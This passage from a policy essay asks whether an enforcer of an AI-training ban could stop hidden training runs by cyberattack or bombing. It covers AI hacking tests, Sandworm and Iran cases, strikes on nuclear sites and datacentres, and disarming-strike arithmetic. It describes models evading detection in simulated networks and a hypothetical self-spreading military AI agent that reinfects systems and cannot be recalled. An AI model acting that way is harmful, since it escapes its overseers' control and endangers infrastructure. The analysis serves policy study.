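None of these tests included a weapons system. Irregular used products that anyone can buy, while an air-defence radar or a missile launcher may run software that few outsiders have seen. The models in AISI's simulations also started with a connection to the network they were attacking, but an attacker may have no connection to a warship at sea.

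A hidden training run would probably be isolated from outside networks, as a military command post would be, so an enforcer that could reliably stop such runs by cyberattack would know how to reach isolated networks. The insiders and tampered equipment this takes would also work against command posts. The ability to stop only connected projects would be much weaker evidence that an enforcer could disable military targets.

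### Defenders with the same models

Defenders can also use models to find and fix flaws. After its tests, OpenAI had Astra write reports and fixes for the flaws it had found, and sent them to the organisations responsible for the software. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. If every defender fixed flaws as fast as attackers found them, a general ability to break into computers would give an enforcer little general power.

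Defenders have the advantage of being able to see their own networks, change them at will and practise on exact copies. They also have the source code of any software they wrote themselves, which helps because Mythos Preview is strong at analysing source code, as the security company XBOW confirmed in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. But an attacker needs only one way in and can choose when to use it, and the defender has to keep the system working during repairs. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) reviewed nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. He concluded that AI would strengthen some on each side, and found no single answer to which side it would help overall.

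Irregular's tests give defenders another reason for hope. Astra's success at evading detection averaged 52%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, even though its other attacking skills improved. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also cautioned that Zero Energy provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

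Detection also matters more in an attack on a whole state than on one datacentre. Suppose an intruder has to wait inside 20 sites before striking, with an independent 90% chance of staying unnoticed at each. It has only about a 12% chance of staying unnoticed at all of them, and one discovery could alert the rest of the country.

### How large a lead the enforcer would have

Transfer therefore matters most when the enforcer's models are well ahead of those its targets can use. In 2026 such leads were short. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in May that GPT-5.5 had nearly matched Mythos Preview within a month of its unveiling. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading models that anyone can download 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

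But a short lead can be decisive. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while the next model, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in every run it finished. A defender one generation behind might not find the weaknesses an attacker is already using.

The enforcer would have no such lead under a worldwide halt, but one sanctioned project could build a very large one. If the length of task its model could complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, as in AISI's trend, while everyone else stood still, that length would be about 34 times greater after two years. AISI warns against treating the trend as a forecast, but it is clear enough that the lead would grow.

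An enforcer with most of the world's chips would have a further advantage, because it could search for flaws longer and in more places. AISI found that models got further into its simulated networks when it let them use more tokens. Each defender would need to match the enforcer's search only on its own systems, but a poor country might struggle to do even that.

The lead would also vary from target to target. The National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to fix flaws within hours and to take old systems offline if they cannot repair or monitor them. A large bank may manage this, but a power company can rarely switch off a working plant to update its controllers, and some of its equipment may be too old to update at all. The owner of a hidden training run has new equipment, a small network and a strong reason to guard it. An enforcer that could break into such a site would therefore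 probably find it easier to get into much of the same country's civilian infrastructure, though not necessarily easier to do lasting damage there.

A sanctioned project could reduce its advantage by sharing its best defensive tools with every state and reporting each flaw it found. OpenAI already plans to offer Astra's advanced cyber abilities to defenders. But each repair might close an enforcer's route into a hidden datacentre. If the enforcer keeps a flaw in common software secret to preserve that route, it also leaves the flaw open in every bank, hospital and ministry that uses the software, including those in states that obey the rules.

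## How much damage cyberattacks can do to a state

A cyberattack can stop one facility, such as a datacentre or a steel mill, and a larger campaign can disrupt a whole sector, such as electricity or banking, for days. Premise 3 of the supremacy argument holds that the means of stopping a training run also work at the scale of a country. For that to be true, cyberattacks would have to be able to paralyse a state for long enough to decide a war. No cyberattack has done this yet, and people disagree about whether this is because cyberattacks are inherently too weak or because human hackers have been too few and too slow.

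### Ukraine before the full-scale invasion

Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) studies five Russian operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017. It attributes four of them to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

In December 2015, Sandworm broke into the control systems of three power companies and disconnected about 30 substations. The hackers also flooded the companies' phone lines with calls and, 90 minutes later, erased data on the affected computers to slow down repairs. Staff restored power by switching to manual control. A year later, Sandworm cut off a substation near Kyiv with a more advanced program, which could in theory have disabled the relays that protect equipment from physical damage. That part failed because the hackers had missed that the control system reversed network addresses, so the equipment could not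 interpret their commands.

In June 2017, Sandworm hid the NotPetya malware in an update to a popular Ukrainian accounting program. It then spread by itself from each infected machine to others on the same network. It showed victims a ransom demand, but no key existed to recover their data. NotPetya reached 65 countries, and its victims included the Russian state oil company Rosneft. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) puts the combined damage from NotPetya and WannaCry, another self-spreading program of 2017, at more than $14 billion.

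The table gives Maschmeyer's figures. The number of computers that NotPetya disabled is one Ukrainian expert's estimate.

| Attack | Preparation | Scale | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | One agency's computers | Within about 20 hours, from backups, before election day |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people, under 1% of the population | 6 hours |
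| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | 203 megawatts, enough for about 600,000 Ukrainian households | 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | 500,000 computers in Ukraine | Data lost for good; cost about 0.5% of Ukraine's GDP that year |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets in four countries | Victims could recover their data |

Maschmeyer found no sign that Russia had timed any of the five cyberattacks to help its army or its diplomats. The 2015 blackout deprived Ukraine of about 0.015% of a day's energy consumption, and few Ukrainian news outlets covered it. He credits only NotPetya with a measurable effect on the balance of power. Even after that attack, Ukraine kept moving towards the European Union, and the United States imposed sanctions on Russia.

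### Cyberattacks that accompanied military force

Russia had good reason to use its best cyber weapons when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. As the invasion began, hackers disabled modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat and used by Ukrainian forces. Customers elsewhere in Europe also lost their connections. Later that year, Sandworm caused another power cut while Russian missiles were hitting the grid. In *The End of the Gray Zone?*, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe the opening cyberattacks on communications and energy as limited in scale, and say that Ukraine recovered quickly. Russian hackers then mostly went back to information warfare and to gathering intelligence for missile and drone strikes.

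Russia's invasion of Ukraine is probably the best test so far of whether a leading cyber power can paralyse a country with cyberattacks. The test is imperfect because Ukraine already had years of practice at repairing the damage they cause. Russia may also have expected a quick victory and wanted to keep the infrastructure intact for itself.

Iran has suffered more widespread disruption. Bahrami and colleagues attribute a series of attacks there to Israel, including two that disabled about 80% of the country's more than 4,300 petrol stations in October 2021 and about 70% in December 2023. In June 2022, hackers took over controls at a steel mill, spilling molten steel and starting a fire. During Israel's 12-day air campaign in June 2025, hackers reportedly erased data at Bank Sepah, which disrupted pay for Iran's Revolutionary Guards and disabled cash machines. A day later they destroyed $90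 million in cryptocurrency held by the exchange Nobitex. The attacks hit several sectors at times that suited Israel politically. But Bahrami and colleagues found no confirmed change in Iran's behaviour, and Iran kept firing missiles throughout the air campaign.

On 3 January 2026, parts of Caracas lost power while American forces were on their way to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Fox News' *Inside the lightning US strike that overwhelmed Venezuela’s defenses and seized Maduro*, President Trump attributed the blackout to "a certain expertise that we have", and General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Cyber Command had helped clear a path for the helicopters. Internet connections failed in the same areas, according to the monitoring group NetBlocks, cited in IT-Online's *Cyberattack probably took out Caracas power* (2026). Bahrami and colleagues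 say the power cut was brief. *El ciberespacio como campo de batalla* (2026), published by Cubaperiodistas, a Cuban site hostile to the raid, cites experts who saw the sudden, local outage and fairly quick recovery as signs of a cyberattack. It also gives the Venezuelan power company's list of affected substations and lines.

How much of this was hacking is unclear. *Layered Ambiguity*, from the British defence institute RUSI, points out that what Cyber Command did is still unknown and that Venezuela's infrastructure was already fragile. Mark Cancian of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Fox News, "We don't really know what cyber did." More than 150 aircraft took part, using ordinary weapons against Venezuela's air defences. Radio Santa Fe's *Fuerza Espacial de EE.UU revela las armas utilizadas en Venezuela* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says the US Space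 Force's electromagnetic warfare systems also supported the raid.

In the firmest official claim, the CIA's deputy director said that cyber operations produced the intelligence used to find Maduro (Matishak, 2026, *CIA official touts agency’s Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela’s Maduro*). Lohn warns that judging cyber operations by their small and reversible damage may understate the value of the information they collect. Even if hackers caused the whole blackout, they only briefly cut power to parts of one city, which was useful because soldiers were about to land there.

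### Why sceptics expect limited effects

Thomas Rid argues in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013) that cyberattacks are sabotage, espionage or subversion, and that none has been violent enough to count as war. Erik Gartzke's *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) is more relevant to premise 3. He argues that cyber damage is usually temporary, so it does little to decide a conflict unless an armed force can exploit it before the victim recovers. The Caracas raid fits his argument well.

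Maschmeyer tries to explain why the damage is so often small or brief. He starts from the fact that hackers work in secret through systems that belong to someone else. They have to find a weakness, exploit it without being noticed, gain control and keep it until they can do what they came for. If the owner discovers them earlier, the owner can usually remove their software and fix the weakness. This forces hackers to trade off three things:

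- Speed is the time from starting an operation to producing its effect. Hackers who hurry have less time to study the target, so they make more mistakes and have to settle for easier targets.
- Intensity combines how badly each target suffers with how many targets there are. More damage usually means getting into better-protected systems or more of them, which takes longer and gives more people a chance to notice.
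- Control is command over the target system and over the consequences of the attack. To get more of it, hackers have to prepare for longer and attack fewer or less sensitive targets.

Sandworm's attacks illustrate the trade-off between speed, damage and control. The group spent an extra year preparing its second attack on the power grid to do more serious damage, but a mistake about network addresses spoiled it. It prepared NotPetya in only six months and hit a vast number of machines, but could not control where it spread. For BadRabbit, Sandworm made the encryption reversible and relied on victims to install a fake software update. That gave it more control, but preparation took twice as long as for NotPetya and the attack reached only about 200 targets.

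Five operations by one country against another are weak evidence for a general law. The 2015 case also suggests that discovery does not always end an operation, since all the power companies had found the intruders months earlier and done nothing. Healey (2022) objects that the verdict of limited usefulness leaves out several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replies that any operation relying on secret exploitation faces the trade-off, and that such operations tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. If he is right, cyberattacks are least reliable when a state is trying to win a war.

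### Which limits AI could remove

Bahrami and colleagues argue that the trade-off comes from the limits of human hackers, and that AI can overcome it. The lead authors work at Dreadnode, which builds AI hacking agents, and Cisco, which sells network security, so both employers have a commercial interest in the subject. Their argument is strongest on labour and speed. After getting into the Ukrainian power companies' control systems, Sandworm needed another fourteen months to learn how to operate the equipment. A model that can analyse unfamiliar software in hours could greatly shorten this, and an enforcer could run thousands of copies against different targets at once. War on the Rocks also attributes much of the delay at US Cyber Command to how it is organised, saying that it is built for patient intelligence work and takes weeks or months over operations that could help within hours.

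AI may improve control too. A model might have found the reversed addresses in 2016, especially if it could test the attack on a copy of the equipment. But a national grid is hard to copy accurately, so even a very good model could only partly predict the effects of a large attack. Maschmeyer expects AI to help attackers map networks and direct large operations, and also to help defenders detect them.

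Hackers also tend to lose the use of a flaw once they exploit it, because the victim can find and fix it. Bahrami and colleagues answer that an AI system could keep finding new flaws and hold several routes into each target, so losing one would not matter much. The second attack on Iran's petrol stations gives this argument some support, since Iran had had two years to protect them. But two years is a long time in a war, and the attack affected only one sector. A supply of new flaws is also much less useful if the victim disconnects its equipment or runs it by hand.

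AI would do less to remove the need for an insider or tampered equipment at each isolated network. An enforcer might arrange this for one hidden datacentre, but would find it much harder to do for hundreds of power stations and command posts at once.

### Attacking faster than the victim can repair

The most important limit on the damage is probably the victim's ability to repair it. Bahrami and colleagues propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. If AI lets attackers cause new failures faster than people can fix the old ones, the failures accumulate. A power grid that stays down for weeks is as useless to the population as one destroyed by bombs. Attackers could also corrupt backups over a long period, so that restoring from them brings back a damaged system.

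How much damage a cyberattack does can depend on whether attackers can disable systems again after crews restore them. Suppose a country has 1,000 substations, attackers disable 50 a day and crews restore 30 a day. If attackers can disable restored substations again, the number out of service grows by 20 a day, and the whole grid is down after about 50 days. If crews instead disconnect each restored substation from the computer network and run it by hand, the attackers run out of targets after 20 days. By then 400 substations are out of service, and crews need about another two weeks to restore them, so the country recovers after a terrible month.

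The attackers could instead disable all 1,000 sites on the first day, before anyone is warned, but they would first have to get into every site unnoticed. Crews would then need about 33 days to restore them at the same pace, though they might work much faster. In 2015, Ukrainian staff restored about 30 substations in six hours.

Cyberattacks could do more lasting damage if they destroyed equipment. In the Aurora test of 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a 27-ton diesel generator through its controls by repeatedly connecting it to the grid out of sync with it. Bahrami and colleagues imagine AI agents doing such damage across a region, and note that replacing an extra-high-voltage transformer takes 18 months to three years. If attackers could destroy large numbers of these transformers, they might cripple a country for longer than most wars last. But Aurora involved one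 machine in a specially prepared setup, and Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested their regional scenario at scale.

Their evidence from real operations also doesn't fully support their conclusion. They found no complete example of a strategic cyber campaign run by AI. Their closest example is Israel's record against Iran, but much of it dates from 2021 and 2022, before today's language models. They also infer AI's importance largely from Israeli systems that process intelligence and choose targets for air strikes, which doesn't show that AI carried out the hacking. The attacks on Iran may be better evidence of what skilled people can do with years of preparation.

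Dubber and Lazar describe a more persistent threat, a military AI agent that spreads copies of itself across the internet and reinfects systems as their owners clean them. They think defenders might never be sure they had found every copy. In 2025 they wrote that there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent, and that its weakest part was the final stage, in which it decides how to use its access and acts. AI models have since taken over small simulated company networks without human help, which suggests some progress, but no security team was defending those networks. Physical machinery remains harder to attack, and large models need powerful computers. An enforcer would also have reason to fear an agent it could not recall, since the agent might spread to the enforcer's own power grid, much as NotPetya spread back to Russia.

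Dubber and Lazar propose remedies including manual overrides, networks divided into separate parts, and paper or offline records. These should work against a very capable AI, as they do against people, because they leave less to attack. But they cost money, and many operators do not have them. Ukraine was fortunate that its Soviet-era power equipment still had manual controls. A newer, more automated grid may be easier to disable and harder to run by hand, and Maschmeyer accepts that standardised equipment could make large-scale physical damage easier. The ability to improvise therefore differs considerably between countries, and it may be declining.

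### A training run is easier to stop than a country

An enforcer trying to stop a training run has several advantages it would lack in a war. The run's chips have to work together, and the finished model is the only thing the owner wants from it. An enforcer that can erase or corrupt the model and its saved copies may destroy months of work in one night, and it can attack again if the owner starts over. The owner cannot train a model by hand and may be unable to buy spare chips under a ban.

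The enforcer also has more time. A hidden run on a small cluster could last more than a year, so an attack that takes half a year to prepare could still succeed. Even a delay helps the enforcer, because the ban is working as long as no model is finished. In a war, a delay is worth much less unless soldiers are ready to use it. Maschmeyer's trade-off is therefore compatible with an enforcer that can reliably stop training runs, since it could prepare slowly and concentrate on a single target.

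When a cyberattack disables one system, a country can usually fall back on others. If banks close, people can use cash or credit from shopkeepers who know them. Hospitals and military bases have generators, and armies keep their own fuel and radios. These substitutes are worse than what they replace, and in a long blackout people would die for lack of water, heat or medical care. But a state can keep fighting through great hardship, as Ukraine has through years of missile strikes on its power stations. Those strikes have done far more lasting damage than any cyberattack on the stations.

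Premise 3 is therefore unproven for cyber means alone, and it is probably false for now against a large state that has prepared itself. AI makes it quite likely that an enforcer could disrupt several sectors at once, and for longer than Sandworm did. That might be enough to decide a short war against a small, highly automated country with few manual backups, especially if the enforcer could destroy equipment that takes years to replace. A larger country would have time to recover unless the enforcer also had aircraft or troops ready to attack while the power was out.

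## Air strikes and nuclear retaliation

An enforcer that cannot stop a hidden training run by sabotage can try to bomb it. The nearest precedents are air strikes on nuclear plants, including secret ones. The attackers needed very different amounts of military power, so the strikes are mixed evidence on whether stopping one forbidden project requires supremacy over the state that hosts it.

### Strikes on nuclear plants

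| Target | Attacking force | How the attacker dealt with air defences | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, June 1981 | Israel: 8 F-16s carrying 16 bombs, with 6 F-15s as escorts | Surprise and low flight over the desert | Wrecked the reactor before it started up; Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret |
| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria, September 2007 | Israel: 8 fighter-bombers | Low flight and, according to press accounts, jamming of Syrian radar | Wrecked the reactor; Syria did not rebuild it |
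| Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, Iran, June 2025 | Israel: a 12-day air campaign. United States: 7 B-2 stealth bombers with 14 bombs of 13.6 tonnes each, missiles from a submarine, and more than 125 aircraft in all | Israel attacked Iran's air defences for nine days before the American bombers came | Wrecked the main enrichment plants; the Pentagon estimated a delay of up to two years |

Israel had nothing like supremacy over Iraq in 1981. It could not have conquered the country, and it did not control Iraqi airspace. For the strike, it only had to get 14 aircraft to one known building and home again before the defenders could react. Even that might have failed, since Iranian jets had bombed the same site the previous September and done little damage.

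Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid that destroyed Iraq's reactor forced the country onto a slower technical route, but also set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. When an American-led coalition went to war with Iraq in 1991, it soon controlled the sky, but it could not target nuclear plants it did not know about. Its first target list included only two nuclear sites. UN inspectors later found more than twenty, according to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993).

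Syria's reactor was secret too, but Israeli agents had reportedly copied photographs of its interior from a Syrian official's computer. Once Israel knew what the building was, it needed only eight aircraft to destroy it.

Iran was a much harder target. It had built the Fordow plant under roughly 80 metres of mountain rock, and Israel had no bomb that could reach it. The United States had one, but only its B-2 bombers could deliver it. By the time they arrived, Israel had destroyed much of Iran's air defence network. General Caine said that Iran's fighters had not taken off and that its missile crews appeared not to have seen the bombers. The strike on three sites therefore depended on the much wider superiority the attackers already had. The owner of a hidden training run could bury it as Iran buried Fordow, and an enforcer would then need similar superiority to bomb it.

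Even so, the bombing left a lot unfinished. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes an enrichment plant at Isfahan that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, has never inspected. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing that day. Seventeen months later the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026). The agency also could not verify where 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% was, fairly close to the 90% needed for a bomb, although its director thought much of it was in tunnels at Isfahan.

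The bombing also drove out the IAEA's inspectors, who had been visiting Iranian plants almost daily. The agency stopped inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its staff at the end of June, and Iran's president then signed a law suspending cooperation, according to the text of the agency's report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Nuclear sites were attacked again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. By November, inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power station, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports.

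This problem would be worse with a hidden training run. A half-finished model is a set of files that someone can copy onto a few disks and drive away, which is much easier than moving uranium. If copies survive, bombing the datacentre delays the owner only until they find new chips. Under a ban that could take a long time, which is probably the best argument for bombing.

### Drones against datacentres

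A datacentre that isn't hidden is much easier to hit. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their new war on Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) datacentres in the United Arab Emirates. A nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. The Uptime Institute, which certifies datacentres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the few companies that rent out computing on the largest scale. Amazon designs each region to survive the loss of one zone, but the drones disabled two of the three in the Emirates. Banks, payment firms and a delivery company reported disruptions.

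Amazon's facilities in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline more than six months after the strikes, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. Amazon had restored only five computing services at each, and more than 130 were still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain. Water used to fight the fires had added to the damage. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reports that some customers lost data permanently.

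In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards made a more doubtful claim, that they had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Altawell (2026), in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, notes that the claim could not be independently verified. In September, Amazon was still telling customers that it was repairing its Bahrain site, which is some reason to doubt that Iran had destroyed the site.

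Iran carried out the March attack while two much stronger air forces were bombing it. A state with drones or missiles of sufficient range can therefore disable an exposed datacentre without having military supremacy over anyone. AI datacentres should be even easier targets, since The Wall Street Journal describes them as far larger than the facilities Iran hit. They are also far more expensive, at $50 billion or more per gigawatt of capacity. Emirati officials have discussed building them underground and placing drone defences nearby.

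These strikes, however, are a poor guide to stopping a hidden training run. The Amazon sites were unconcealed, above ground and within about 200 miles of Iran. Iran also fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the Emirates during the war, and unsurprisingly a few got through. Few states could hit a disguised site in the middle of a large country.

The sanctioned project would also have large datacentres that are easy to find, so a state attacked by the enforcer might retaliate by striking them or those of the enforcer's allies. AI may help an enforcer keep hackers out, but it is less clear that it can stop every missile. Distance would give an American project some protection, but not a project in the Gulf.

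### Whether states would dare to attack

Whether great powers would attack each other's AI projects is disputed. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that such attacks would succeed or that states would risk them. The owner of a wrecked datacentre can rebuild it or move the training elsewhere. Training AI is also a normal, legitimate activity, and firing missiles at another country's datacentres to stop it would be far outside accepted behaviour. Even hacking could be dangerous, because the United States suggested in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

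Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, identifies a related dilemma in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A state may be able to deny responsibility for a small attack, but such an attack may not achieve much. Crippling the whole American AI industry by physical force would take a large campaign, which the attacker could not conceal and might provoke a nuclear response. The dilemma is milder for an enforcer that has to stop only one cluster, since one covert attack might be enough. But the owner could make an attack look more dangerous by putting the cluster near civilians, which Mueller lists among the ways to make threats of retaliation more believable.

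Hendrycks and Khoja quote and respond to an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who argue that a state threatened with an attack on its AI project may as well continue the project. It loses the project if it halts or if the attack succeeds, but if it continues, the attack might fail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that ignores it, because that state has to spend money and effort on protection instead of research. If it also refuses to talk, it confirms its rivals' suspicions and gives them grounds for stronger action. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials come to understand what superintelligence could do, and note that mutual assured destruction would have seemed absurd in 1930. They also deny that deterrence needs exact limits, pointing out that the United States has never specified which cyberattacks would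 bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

The reply about protection is reasonable, but it means that a determined state could force its rivals to choose between serious escalation and giving up. The power grid example is weaker. Rivals may have left the grid alone because they had no reason to attack it, or because taking it down is very hard.

Oscar Delaney later tried to put numbers on the disagreement. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, divides the MAIM argument into three claims, with the United States as the leader in AI:

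1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He gives this about 70%.
2. If so, China will attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months. He gives this about 60%.
3. If China does, the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. He gives this about 60% too.

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25%. Each is one person's judgement, but the second and third show where he sees the difficulty. He thinks a determined China could do considerable damage without using nuclear weapons and has a strong strategic case for doing so. His main doubt about the second claim is whether Chinese leaders and institutions could bring themselves to start.

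In Delaney's scenario the saboteur is the weaker power in AI, so its success would be another case of disabling a rival's AI project without having general military supremacy. Hendrycks and Khoja describe such sabotage as self-defence against a bid for dominance.

A worldwide ban would make enforcement easier to justify, at least to its signatories, but would not make a nuclear-armed violator less dangerous. If the enforcer does not dare to attack such a state, it cannot disable AI projects there, however good its weapons are.

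### What a disarming strike has to do

A nuclear-armed state can make attacking it disastrous even if it can't win the war. It only needs some weapons that will survive the attack and can reach the attacker's cities. Retaliation with these weapons is called a second strike. To prevent one, the attacker needs a disarming strike, which destroys or disables every nuclear weapon before the defender can fire it.

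Submarines are usually the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to destroy. A missile submarine can stay hidden underwater for months, and a single one may carry enough warheads to ruin a country. An attacker has to find every submarine on patrol and sink them all at nearly the same time, because the loss of one would warn the others. Mobile launchers are trucks that carry missiles along roads or through forests. A truck may move between the time a satellite photographs it and the time a bomb lands, so the attacker has to follow each one continuously. The attacker also has to destroy or disable missiles in hardened silos, bombers that may already be in the air, and any warheads in underground stores.

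Instead of destroying the weapons, an attacker could try to block the order to use them. Command systems include warning sensors, the leaders who decide, and the communications that carry their orders to the crews. Jamming or hacking these systems might keep hundreds of weapons on the ground at once. But James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote another chapter in the RAND collection, points out that this would be temporary. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before anyone restored contact. Some states also prepare for the loss of their leaders. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister telling its commander what to do if the government has been destroyed.

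### Whether advanced AI could do it

Those who think AI could defeat nuclear deterrence usually argue first that it would speed up invention. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with superhuman AI scientists could develop and field new weapons much faster than its rivals, and might be able to destroy those rivals without fear of retaliation. Rendall and colleagues report worries that AI could make a strategic monopoly possible by locating submarines and mobile launchers or by perfecting missile defence. AI might piece together faint clues from satellites, underwater microphones and intercepted messages in ways no human team could. Even before today's AI, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate weapons were making nuclear forces easier to find and destroy.

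Fearon thinks even superintelligence is unlikely to give an attacker enough confidence to attempt a disarming strike. Such a strike consists of thousands of uncertain steps by people and machines, and the attacker can never rehearse it against the real target. AI could run simulations, but these would rest on assumptions nobody could check. The defender can also make the strike harder at modest cost, for instance with decoys. He cites Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that combining the large amount of sensor data involved may be impossible for any computer in the time available.

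A state that fears its missile submarines are becoming easier to detect in the oceans could move them into a lake, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. Fearon passes on a suggestion that the United States use Lake Superior, Russia Lake Baikal and China Lake Qinghai. A state could also protect its command systems from hackers by disconnecting them more thoroughly and giving crews printed tables of random codes.

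States can respond similarly to missile defence, by adding decoys and missiles that change course, or by avoiding missiles altogether. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. Fearon also suggests that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's country in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs. That would be a horrifying way to restore deterrence, but it would be hard to prevent with any missile shield.

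Fearon's argument is persuasive for a large nuclear power that sees the threat coming, but weaker if the enforcer's lead grows faster than the other side can build and adapt. He admits that the balance can shift if nuclear forces stay as they are while the attacker improves. His confidence in disconnected systems is also a little optimistic, since saboteurs have got into isolated networks before through insiders or infected equipment. He accepts that an AI able to control the minds of leaders or officers would defeat his countermeasures, though he regards this as fanciful.

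Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage only if it undermines nuclear deterrence, and that rivals who expect this have a strong reason to attack first. A rival might gamble that a limited strike on datacentres and chip factories would not lead to all-out nuclear war. An enforcer approaching a strategic monopoly would therefore face a dangerous period when others could see the monopoly coming and still had the means to stop it.

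Rendall and colleagues warn that even groundless worries about a first strike might make states quick to fire in a crisis. They also mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, which might appeal to a weaker state that was losing ground. An enforcer that searches military networks for hidden clusters could accidentally raise fears of a first strike, because a nuclear power that finds an intruder near its command systems may assume an attack is coming.

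### Ten datacentres and 300 launchers

An enforcer that fails to stop a hidden training run can try again, but a disarming strike has to work the first time. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. If the attacker makes *k* attempts on each target, its chance of stopping all *n* targets is (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*)^*n*.

| Task | Success per attempt | Attempts on each target | Average number missed | Chance of missing none |
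|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hidden sites | 80% | 3 | 0.08 | 92% |
| 300 launchers | 80% | 1 | 60 | About 1 in 10^29 |
| 300 launchers | 99% | 1 | 3 | 5% |
| 300 launchers | 80% | 3 | 2.4 | 9% |
| 20 launchers | 99% | 1 | 0.2 | 82% |

A method that fails one time in five is good enough against the ten sites. It has only a 0.8% chance of failing three times in a row at a given site, and the enforcer can spread its attempts over months. The same method used once against each of 300 launchers would leave about 60 able to fire. To have a 90% chance of disabling all 300, the attacker would need a method that fails only about once in 2,850 attempts.

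Aiming three weapons at each launcher helps less than one might expect, even if their failures are unrelated. Usually the failures would be related. For example, if the attacker is wrong about where a truck-mounted launcher is, all three weapons will miss it.

Missile defence could improve the attacker's chances. If the attacker destroys 99% of the launchers and shoots down 90% of the missiles fired by the rest, the chance that nothing gets through rises to about 74%, assuming one missile per launcher. Nobody has come near that level of performance in war, and the attacker would still have about a one in four chance of losing at least one city.

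A small arsenal is easier to destroy completely. With a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, an attack on 20 launchers has an 82% chance of destroying them all. A very capable enforcer might therefore threaten a small nuclear power's deterrent long before it could threaten Russia's. But launcher counts can be misleading, because one of the 20 might be a submarine with a dozen or more missiles.

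All these figures assume that each success or failure is independent. A shared flaw in command systems would break that assumption and help the attacker. Suppose all 300 launchers need orders from one network, and the attacker has a 50% chance of shutting it down. The chance that none of them fires is then about 50%, and it would be the same with 3,000 launchers. If the shutdown lasted for days, the attacker could also strike the launchers repeatedly, as it could with hidden datacentres.

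This is the most worrying route to a disarming strike, and general skill at breaking into computers could help with it. But a nuclear state can use separate networks for submarines and land forces, and can give crews orders in advance. The attacker would also have to trust that the flaw still existed on the day of the strike and that the defender had not planted it as a trap. If either assumption was wrong, the attacker might face all 300 launchers instead of three.

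Shared causes can work against the enforcer too. Its 80% success rate against hidden sites might mean that one site in five is too deep for its bombs. Repeating the attack would then achieve nothing, and the chance of stopping all ten sites would fall from 92% to about 11%.

### Non-nuclear and nuclear states

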